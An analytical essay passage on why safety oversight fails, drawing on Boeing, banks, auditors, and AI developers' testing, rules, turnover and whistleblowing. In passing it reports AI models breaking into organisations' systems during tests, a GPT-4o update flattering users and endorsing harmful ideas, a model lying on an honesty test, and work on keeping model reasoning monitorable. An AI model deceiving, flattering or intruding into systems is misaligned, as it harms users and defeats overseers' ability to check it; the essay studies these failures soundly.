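On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon, and eight people had minor injuries. The panel was a *door plug*, which fills an opening in the fuselage where an extra exit could go. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) that the four bolts meant to hold the plug down were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

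In September 2023 someone at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the plug so that a contractor could replace five damaged rivets next to it. Boeing's rules required a *removal record*, which would have listed the parts to put back and called for an inspection, but nobody created one. The next day someone closed the plug without its bolts, and insulation soon covered the area. The inspector who signed off the rivets had no way of knowing there was anything else to check.

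This was a safety lapse in the strict sense, since Boeing's own rules required the record. It also happened soon after large changes in the workforce. Boeing had cut production and staff after two fatal 737 MAX crashes and then during the pandemic. In 2022 it began hiring quickly to raise production again, and took on people who had never worked in manufacturing.

Only one of the 24 people on Boeing's door team had ever removed a door plug, and that person was on holiday, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing*. Of the five team members the NTSB interviewed, one had about 25 years' experience with 737 doors and the other four had less than two. New staff had little chance to learn the job. From 2022 to September 2023, Boeing had records of plug removals on only six aircraft, roughly one in a hundred, at a factory that was building at least 30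 a month.

Boeing taught door work mainly on the job. It had no list of tasks for trainees to master and no record of who had done what, so a manager who needed someone to open a door plug couldn't look up who knew how. Before raising production, Boeing checked whether it had enough parts and workers, but it never assessed the risks of relying on less experienced workers.

#### Was inexperience to blame?

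The NTSB could not find out who opened the plug. It interviewed 17 people who worked on the production line, and none said they knew, so it couldn't establish whether the person who opened it understood the rule. At least one person at the factory understood it, because an entry in the message tracker the day before said that any removal would need a record first.

The problem was also older than the new workforce. Boeing's instruction on removing parts was more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing had revised it 11 times in ten years, and workers had been failing to follow it for at least that long. If experienced workers also failed to create removal records, a confusing rule is probably a better explanation than new staff, although newcomers must have found it even harder to follow.

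Workers also told investigators that they felt pressure to work fast, the Washington Examiner reports, so this case can't separate the effects of turnover from those of production pressure. The NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight. It accepted that relatively inexperienced staff can meet safety standards if they have all three. It also warned that people who learn on the job can pick up their trainers' bad habits, so keeping veterans doesn't always prevent lapses.

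The door plug case suggests that turnover is most dangerous for steps that are rare and badly explained. Workers who fit ordinary doors every day soon learn how to do it, but they might wait years to open a plug. AI developers have many rare steps, and some that nobody has ever done. When OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in September 2026, even the company's longest-serving employees had never taken a model through that process. In such cases, clear written instructions may matter more than long service.

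### Who left OpenAI, and when

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. The company promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's work to other parts of the company, according to the Washington Post report on GPT-4o's testing, which the Sun Journal reprinted.

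Fortune reported that month, citing people who knew the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team had never come close to getting a fifth of the computing power. If that is right, OpenAI was failing to keep a public promise about safety, although it still had three years left to do so. It could also have argued that it had promised the computing power for work on the problem, not for one team.

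The shortage of chips came before the resignations, so they can't have caused it. Leike wrote when he left that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", so his departure looks more like a symptom of that than a cause. Sutskever's departure is harder to interpret, because he had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive the previous November and had been absent from the company since Altman returned.

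The end of Superalignment and the hurried tests of GPT-4o both happened in the spring of 2024, but a different group, the preparedness team, ran the tests, and Leike resigned only after the launch. The priorities that Leike described could have caused both the turmoil in one team and the rush in the other.

More of OpenAI's safety leaders have left since then. Mint reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's safety chief, and David Robinson, who led the writing of its system cards, have left, and that three safety researchers were dismissed. Robinson said he was leaving because the company was not careful enough, so his resignation is also partly a symptom of existing problems. But it could cause further harm if his successors don't know why the cards report what they do. Outsiders could look for this by comparing the cards from before and after he left to see whether any tests disappear without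 explanation.

#### How long do people stay?

Robinson also remarked that after three and a half years he was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. This could be due to high turnover or to fast growth, as in the imaginary company of 4,000.

Retention rates avoid this problem because they follow the people a company has already hired. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of its recruits after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Yet nobody at Anthropic noticed for months that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, so high retention doesn't guarantee good monitoring.

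These are also figures for whole companies. Anthropic could keep 80% of its recruits and still lose most of the people who test its models. To learn whether turnover predicts lapses, a researcher would need the turnover rate for each safety team, the reasons people left and the dates of any lapses. It would also help to compare each team's rate with that of other technical teams at the same company, since AI researchers get many job offers and leave for reasons unrelated to safety.

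### When the team moves and the people stay

Reorganisation can have some of the same effects without anyone leaving the company. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Frequent reorganisations made it hard for them to get the knowledge and maintain the working relationships they needed.

The ethics staff's influence depended heavily on their relationships with colleagues. An ethics specialist might spend six months persuading a product manager to add a test, only for the manager to move to another division. If the test was only an informal agreement between them, she has to start again with a new manager who has a launch in three weeks. Ali and colleagues' evidence comes from the ethics staff, and they did not count how many safeguards disappeared this way. But the staff's accounts describe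 a plausible route to lapses that a count of resignations would miss.

In August 2026 Google was carrying out a reorganisation of this kind, moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from Google DeepMind, which builds its models, to its global affairs division, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The team assesses whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. The global affairs division handles government relations, lobbying and public policy, according to Darth Sahara (2026), *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, a Russian news report that relays Quartz.

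Several members of the team worried that they would lose independence and access to DeepMind's developers. Helen King, the vice-president who leads the team, said its work would not change and it would keep its headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind. Google said it wanted to bring its safety and responsibility teams together to give them more influence over its models and products.

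The worry about access seems better founded than the worry about independence. Testers who no longer report to the laboratory that builds the models might find it easier to criticise the models, although people in a lobbying division have their own reasons to dislike bad news. But testers in another division may learn that the developers have changed a model only if someone remembers to tell them, whereas testers who work alongside the developers can hear about it over lunch. Drug plants that share a site with their company's researchers have better quality records, which fits this concern.

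Reorganisations can also fix problems caused by earlier arrangements. OpenAI, for example, promised to centralise its incident response, which was a sensible answer to the confusion before the Hugging Face attack. Google's move could turn out equally well. King's assurances are specific enough for the team to check, by comparing how long it has the finished model before each release with how long it used to have.

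## Does weak oversight predict evasion of review?

Google's AI responsibility team could keep everything that Helen King promised it and still be unable to stop a release.

Oversight has four parts: reviewers' independence from the product line, their information about what the developers have done, their power to stop the work, and some checking by people outside the company. Reviewers are independent if their pay and promotion don't depend on a launch. A company can be strong in one part and weak in another. For example, a reviewer who answers only to the board but reads only one-page summaries is independent but poorly informed. A tester who sits beside the developers knows what they have done, but can't stop the work if the role is only advisory.

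It is hard to test whether weak oversight leads to evasion, because people have little reason to evade a weak review. Suppose the review panel at one developer holds up 20 of every 100 releases, and managers evade it five times a year by labelling new models as updates. The panel at a second developer has never held up a release, so nobody bothers to evade it. The second developer has weaker oversight but less evasion. It may well miss more tests, though, since nobody sends back incomplete reports. Weak oversight could therefore increase missed tests while reducing evasion.

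### Risk officers at 72 banks

Banks employ risk officers to restrain traders and executives whose bonuses reward risky bets. Some banks give the job to a senior executive and others to someone with little standing. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger risk controls, lower risk*, tested whether the difference matters. They studied 72 American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

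The two economists read each bank's public filings for 1994 to 2009 and scored its risk management on six measures. Four covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two covered whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average. The economists then used a statistical method to combine the six into one index.

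Banks that scored higher on this index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, better profits and lower *tail risk* during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Tail risk is the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, or about 12 days a year. For the average bank, the fall was 4.7%. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index had about 11% less tail risk.

The results for the whole period from 1995 to 2010 are more convincing because the economists could compare each bank with itself in other years, which controls for any permanent difference between cautious and reckless banks. A one-standard-deviation rise in a bank's index was associated with 13.2% lower tail risk the following year, which would reduce the average fall on a bad day from 4.7% to about 4.1%.

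After a scare, a bank might both cut its risks and promote its risk officer, making it seem that the promotion reduced the risks. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore used the improvements that other banks of similar size had made between 1998 and 2000 to predict each bank's later score. Tail risk was still lower where the predicted score was higher. This makes it less likely that greater caution after a scare explains the whole result, but banks of similar size also share regulators and lines of business, which could affect their risks directly. Ellul and Yerramilli think the lower risk is partly due to the bank's caution and partly due to the risk officer's stronger position.

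It is also unclear which part of the index accounts for its link to tail risk. When the index was replaced with separate measures of the officer's relative pay and the board's oversight, neither predicted changes in tail risk within a bank. Having a risk officer was not enough by itself, since the share of banks with one rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, in the middle of the crisis.

Bad experiences did not reliably improve oversight either. The banks with the highest tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks in the years that followed, and did not strengthen it any faster. This is a reason to doubt that the Hugging Face attack will lead OpenAI to fix its oversight.

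A bank's losses are only loosely related to evasion of review, since a trader can lose large sums on a position that everyone approved. The study is good evidence that higher standing for internal checkers is associated with less dangerous behaviour, but only indirect evidence that higher standing stops people from avoiding the checkers.

### Skilled auditors and independent auditors

Misconduct by executives is closer to evasion of review. In *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, Ege (2013) studied internal auditors, the employees who check whether a company's controls work. He used a confidential survey by their professional body, covering 617 firms between 2000 and 2009, to score each firm's internal audit department on its staff's experience, certification and training, its size, its relationship with the board's audit committee, and whether the company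 used it to train future managers.

He then searched US enforcement actions and settled shareholder lawsuits for credible allegations that senior executives had deliberately broken the law. The average probability of such an allegation was 9.9%. It was about 2.3 percentage points lower at a firm whose internal auditors scored one standard deviation above the mean, after he controlled for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the outside auditor. In the published version (Ege, 2015), the link also holds after adjustment for the quality of the firm's other internal controls.

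These are only the allegations that came to light, so detection bias could distort the result in either direction. Suppose a third of misconduct at ordinary firms emerges, roughly the rate Dyck and colleagues estimated for corporate fraud. The observed rate of 9.9% at those firms then implies a true rate of about 30%. If good auditors raise the share that emerges to a half, the observed rate of 7.6% at their clients implies a true rate of about 15%, and the auditors have halved misconduct. But if good auditors help companies settle problems quietly, so that only a quarter emerges, the true rate is still about 30% and the auditors have not reduced misconduct.

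Ege also split the score into competence and objectivity, which is the auditors' independence from the managers they check. Only competence predicted less misconduct. After their misconduct came out, firms tended to hire more experienced and better-qualified auditors, but their auditors' objectivity changed no more than at similar firms without a scandal.

This does not fit well with the common view that independence matters most, but the survey may have measured independence badly. An auditor may formally report to the board and still depend on the finance director for a promotion. Executives planning a fraud might also prefer weak auditors, in which case poor auditing would be partly a result of the misconduct.

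Other research is mixed. Ismael and Kamel found that British companies with more competent internal auditors inflated their reported earnings less, and that competence mattered more than independence. *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality*, a Malaysian study, at first found that better internal audit went with more suspicious accounts, the opposite of its hypothesis. The subtitle of *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2015) refers to "the joint importance of independence and competence". That seems the most sensible reading, because auditors need to understand the work to find a problem and may not report it if they answer to the person responsible.

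### The 737 MAX

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate much of its checking to *authorised representatives*, who are employees of the manufacturer but act for the agency. Boeing's representatives did such checking for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

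The fullest account of the oversight is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

Boeing's handling of MCAS closely fits the definition of circumvention. Greater scrutiny of MCAS could have meant more certification work and more pilot training. According to an internal email from June 2013, Boeing planned to avoid both by describing MCAS as part of an existing system, the speed trim function. An authorised representative, whose job was to protect the FAA's review, agreed to the plan and so helped to narrow that review.

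The representatives also failed to pass on information. In 2016 one of them asked colleagues at Boeing what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data, the problems that later brought down both aircraft. The colleagues dismissed some of the concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly, and the representative did not take them to the FAA. In a Boeing simulator test, one of the company's pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. No rule required Boeing to share the test.

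In November 2016, during the certification of the MAX, Boeing surveyed the people who did this delegated work, and more than 520 took part. Among the authorised representatives who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those had experienced it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, the schedule, and the confusion of serving as both the FAA's representative and Boeing's expert. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, stressed to the committee that 97% knew how to report such pressure.

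The survey is valuable because Boeing conducted it before either crash, so hindsight can't have influenced the answers. But it measures how people felt, not what they did, and there is no comparable figure for FAA employees or for representatives at other manufacturers, so 39% might be normal. The FAA later sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020, according to a government report cited in Claims Journal (2020).

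According to career officials, FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request in several cases. This weakened the outside oversight that was supposed to make up for the representatives' lack of independence.

The committee also describes warnings that reached Boeing's board but changed little. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's Renton factory, told the head of the 737 programme in June 2018 that exhausted staff were bypassing established processes, and recommended a temporary shutdown. He later took his concerns to the general counsel, the chief executive and the board. Boeing did not slow production until after the second crash. The committee found no evidence that the production faults Pierson described contributed to either crash, but the case shows that directors may not act on the warnings they receive.

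The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone is too simple an explanation for crashes. Barkett and colleagues see the same self-certification at AI developers. The comparison is reasonable, but Boeing's representatives had a formal duty to a regulator, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no such duty and answers to the company's leadership.

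### What OpenAI's directors were told

In the winter of 2022, OpenAI's board was considering three contentious additions to GPT-4. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that the chief executive, Sam Altman, told directors that the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved all three. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one.

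If this is accurate, the directors were about to make a decision based on false information, and they found out because one of them asked for a document. This doesn't establish that Altman meant to mislead them, since he might have misunderstood the safety board's decision or repeated what someone told him. Either way, a director who trusted the summary would have been wrong about two of the three features.

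Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes on several occasions. OpenAI's new board replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the old board's November 2023 decision to dismiss Altman and found that product safety concerns did not drive it. Both statements could be true, because directors may lose trust in an executive over inaccurate information about safety processes without thinking that any product is dangerous.

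The dismissal also showed the limits of the board's power. The directors had the legal right to remove Altman, but after they did, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. He was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat. A future director who finds a false statement in a safety briefing will know about this outcome. A board whose strongest sanction could destroy the company might be less able to enforce a review than a middle manager who can delay one launch by a week.

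### Testers who thought GPT-4o was slightly off

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered its users and endorsed some of their harmful ideas. The company withdrew it within days and published an account of what had gone wrong.

The new version had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. But some expert testers who used the model by hand had told OpenAI that its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, its word for this kind of flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

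Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was to put the results of the automated tests and the user trial above the testers' judgement. The testers judged independently and had better information than anyone else, but they had no agreed way to stop the launch when they were uneasy about it.

Nobody evaded a review here, and OpenAI does not seem to have broken a rule. The decision is also hard to judge without knowing how often testers feel uneasy. If they had thought something was slightly off in nine earlier launches that turned out well, ignoring them a tenth time would be understandable, but it would also be a good example of how past luck leads people to discount warnings.

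Franzen reports in VentureBeat that, as a remedy, OpenAI would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking an update, and give more weight to experienced testers' judgement. These changes give testers more power only if someone outside the launch team decides when a concern is serious enough to block an update.

### Who decides whether a rule applies?

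The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. The company had published safety reports for earlier models of this kind, but it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model and so thought a report was unnecessary. When CyberScoop asked about this for *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a spokesperson pointed to the new Preparedness Framework and to a 2023 post in which OpenAI said it would prioritise safety testing for models more powerful than the industry's current best.

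SplxAI, a company that sells security testing, ran more than 1,000 simulated cases and concluded that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. The comparison was a little unfair to GPT-4.1 because the testers used instructions written for the older model. They got better results after spending four or five hours writing new ones. But many customers would have reused their old instructions too, and OpenAI could have warned them in a safety report.

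Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepted that people could disagree about whether such models need testing. He also thought it better to drop a commitment than to keep it and ignore it. He complained that OpenAI had not said clearly that it was backing away from an earlier promise.

A missing card is a lapse only if a rule required one. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided it did not apply. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives three later examples from the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks developers' promises.

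- OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattack in February 2026 but did not apply all the safeguards against misbehaviour by the model that the framework seemed to require. It said that the wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work alone for long periods. It had no robust way to test for that ability.
- Google promised new safety evaluations for updates with meaningful new capabilities. That month it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google said the evaluations of the older model applied, and later added that it had run further tests.
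- xAI set a rule in August 2025 against releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding.

The xAI case is the clearest, because the model exceeded a numerical limit. Google's is the weakest, because the company may have done adequate tests without publishing them. In all three cases, the company that wanted to release the model also decided what its own promise meant. An outside body might have agreed with some of these interpretations, but none had the authority to decide before the release.

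These cases can't show that weak oversight predicts evasion. Every leading developer interprets its own rules, so there is no group with stronger oversight for comparison. Campaigners also find only disputes that leave public evidence, such as a score above a published limit.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

A company that can interpret its own rules can usually rewrite them too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing if a model reached certain capabilities before adequate safeguards were ready. The third version, from February 2026, dropped that commitment.

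Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a reason that concerns oversight more than speed. In a passage quoted by Gallagher, he wrote that the old rule had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model was dangerous could have forced a very costly slowdown while competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

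Karnofsky's account is unusual because it comes from someone who helped write the rule, and it points to a problem with giving reviewers power. If a finding can only stop the company, reviewers will be under pressure not to make it. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 40% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. If crossing it means an extra week of safeguards, she can err on the side of caution. If it means a pause that might lose the company its place in the market, her managers will want much better evidence, and the evidence rarely satisfies them.

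A less drastic consequence could therefore produce more honest findings. That is a reasonable defence of the rewrite, but a company that only wanted to avoid pausing would say the same thing. One test would be whether Anthropic's testers report dangerous capabilities earlier, and with less certainty, than they did under the old policy.

The change also affects what outsiders can count as a lapse, because carrying on without adequate safeguards would have been one in 2025 but may not be now. Gallagher adds that Anthropic had already published a second, less detailed document to satisfy California's law, so the more detailed promises are in a policy that the law doesn't enforce.

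### Meta's automated reviews

Oversight can also weaken when fewer people do it. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the privacy and societal risks of new product features. Until then, human assessors had examined most changes before launch. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, people would still examine new and complex issues, and it would audit the automated decisions.

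The plan concerned features on services such as Instagram more than the release of AI models, but NPR's documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people. Automation avoids the lapses that come from boredom when people do many reviews in a day, and it frees the remaining experts for the cases that need them.

The weakness of automated review is that its information comes from the people who want to launch. A human reviewer who reads "minor change to recommendations" can ask to see the change, whereas an automated one may have only the description. If Meta carried out 10,000 reviews a year, automated 9,000 of them, and product teams misdescribed 1% of those, 90 changes would go through review with false descriptions. Auditing a random tenth of the decisions would catch about nine, and only if the auditors checked the features as well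 as the questionnaires.

### Auditors and resident evaluators

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that AI companies should have internal auditors who report to the board instead of to senior management, as is standard at large banks. They would check whether the testing, safeguards and reporting worked as management claimed, roughly as Toner did when she asked for the approvals, but would not test models themselves. They could also take complaints from staff.

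Schuett accepts that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors good enough to recognise a bad practice. Ege's results suggest he is right to worry about auditors' ability, as does the case of Wells Fargo, where auditors missed the pattern behind the false accounts.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. It is still unclear how much either company has delivered. METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face attack, but that was before the pledge, and they were investigating a single incident. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra after the pledge, but it was testing a finished model for biological risks, and access to a model doesn't let a tester see whether staff skipped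 meetings. To judge whether the companies have kept their promise, outsiders would need to know the evaluators' names, what they may read, whether they may publish without permission, and who can remove them.

Who chooses and pays the evaluators probably matters a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck a sample of their readings. Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Under the new one, they were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

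This experiment is closer to evasion of review than anything in the research on banks, and its random assignment makes the evidence stronger. But it changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether the payment, the random choice or the rechecking produced most of the improvement. Pollution also has an agreed unit and a legal limit, whereas two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

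#### Do outsiders know enough?

Developers can reply that outsiders don't understand the models well enough to check them. Barkett and colleagues, who favour outside evaluation, concede much of this. People learn to assess frontier models largely by building them, so the expertise is concentrated in the companies and outsiders fall further behind each year. If competence matters as much as Ege found, an independent auditor who is two years behind may be of little use.

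That objection is serious when outsiders are deciding whether a model is dangerous, but much weaker when they are checking whether a company did what it said. They don't need to understand neural networks to find out whether a safety board approved three features or one, whether testers used the final version of a model, or whether a score of 71.9% is above a limit of 50%. Many of the lapses and disputes described so far left records that a careful accountant could have checked.

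The other objection is that an audit can become a formality. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX had complied with the agency's regulations, and an unfinished FAA review of MCAS reached the same conclusion about Boeing's conduct. An auditor who compared Boeing's paperwork with the rules might have passed the aircraft. Gallagher expects the same at AI developers. She thinks Anthropic designed the document it wrote for California to be easy to satisfy, so an auditor who checked the company against it would probably find that it had complied.

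Her preferred model is accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator supervises it, so a company can't pass its audit by weakening its own rules. Illinois's audit law will allow this if auditors check developers only against the developers' own frameworks. A developer with strict rules could then fail for missing a deadline while one with almost no rules passed, and both would learn to commit to less.

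## Why do staff stay silent and companies fail to disclose?

An outside auditor can check only what she knows about. She usually learns of a lapse once an employee who noticed it has told someone in authority and the company has then told people outside.

As with injuries on building sites, staff may not report a failure to managers, or the company may not disclose it. Even completely open managers can't disclose what staff never told them. Staff who see their company keep failures quiet may decide there is no point in reporting the next one, and managers who hear nothing can truthfully say they had nothing to disclose.

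### Fear and futility

In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that employees keep quiet when they share a belief that speaking up is dangerous, pointless or both. They thought managers create these beliefs, mostly without meaning to, by avoiding bad news and assuming that they know best. This argument was theoretical, but in 2003 they and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees. Thirty-four recalled feeling unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Some had feared punishment, some had expected nothing to change, and worry about looking like a troublemaker was also common.

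Fear of retaliation and the expectation of being ignored both keep staff silent, but they need different remedies. Suppose a tester thinks that objecting to a launch has a 20% chance of damaging her career and a 5% chance of changing the decision. A law that protected her perfectly would remove the risk to her career, but she would still expect only a 5% chance of changing the decision. That expectation can change only if managers sometimes act on objections.

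*Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), by James Detert and Amy Edmondson, describes rules about speaking up that employees follow even though their company may never have stated them. They avoid criticising a project their boss is attached to, going over the boss's head, or embarrassing the boss in front of others. They think they need solid data or a solution before speaking up, and they expect outspoken people to have worse careers. Employees who held these beliefs more strongly kept quiet more often, even after Detert and Edmondson allowed for other influences. People seem to bring many of these rules from earlier jobs, so a new manager who wants criticism may not get it.

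The rule that staff need solid data before they speak up could be especially harmful in AI testing, where early evidence of danger is often vague. The testers who thought GPT-4o's behaviour was slightly off told OpenAI, but a tester who thought she needed data first would have said nothing.

### What people say they would do

Silence is hard to study because people who kept quiet are difficult to find, so many researchers describe an invented case of wrongdoing and ask people whether they would report it. Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran's *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples (18,781 people) and compared such intentions with real reports. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing all correlated more strongly with what people said they would do than with what people had done.

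A survey in which 90% of an AI developer's staff say they would report a skipped test is weak evidence that they will, because answering a hypothetical question doesn't put their next promotion at risk. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that workplace features best predicted retaliation against whistleblowers, which supports studying the organisation more than the personalities of the people who complain.

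For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) used anonymised data on nearly two million reports by employees of American public companies, supplied by a company that runs hotlines for other firms. Companies whose staff used the hotline more went on to have fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts, though an executive might take a busy hotline as a sign of misconduct. In a 2018 summary of the research, they wrote that a one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

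More reports probably don't prevent lawsuits by themselves. A company whose managers listen may receive more reports and also treat its staff and customers better. Every company in the data had chosen to buy a hotline, so the study can't show what would happen at one that didn't want to hear from its staff. Its results do fit Edmondson's finding that hospital units with more reported errors seemed to be more open. A developer that boasts of receiving no internal safety complaints gives outsiders a reason to worry.

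### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose *vested equity*, a share in the company they had already earned, which for many was worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later spoke about the tests in India, refused to sign and believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

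Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to equity, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then published documents that made his ignorance harder to believe. In April 2023, Altman had signed the papers that let the company take back equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling a departing employee that keeping the equity depended on signing a release. Executives sometimes sign papers without reading them closely, so the signatures don't prove that either man knew. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

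A threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. This one would have worked best on long-serving staff, who knew the most and had the most equity to lose. Nobody knows how much they would otherwise have said. In June 2024, after OpenAI had released former staff from the exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI risks. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, so the exit agreements were evidently not their only reason for caution.

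The next month, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing certain information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

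### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni worked on *monitorability*, which means keeping models' written reasoning clear enough for people to check. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

Both sides agree on much of what happened. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at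 2 p.m. and fired them.

Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research and had a legitimate reason to talk to at least one of them. METR had hired him to help it read the logs of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

The two sides disagree about nearly everything else. The researchers gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies. OpenAI answered on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express printed in full.

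| Disputed point | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | The three broke clear policies on sensitive information. Raising safety concerns had nothing to do with it. | They acted within their jobs and the norms of the time. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. |
| Confidential information | An investigation found that they had mishandled it. OpenAI has not said publicly what it was. | They never gave any to anyone outside the company, and were not The Information's source. |
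| Signal | OpenAI had not approved its use, but this was not the only reason. | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice. OpenAI's leaders cited them as a reason. |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The company had no problem with the access itself. | OpenAI told her this was why it fired her. She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes. |
| Other grounds | There was a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. | They never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. |

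OpenAI has evidence that it won't publish, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. Employers rarely discuss dismissals in public, and OpenAI also has secrets to protect. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, describes the October arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device in a conference room used by the company's leaders.

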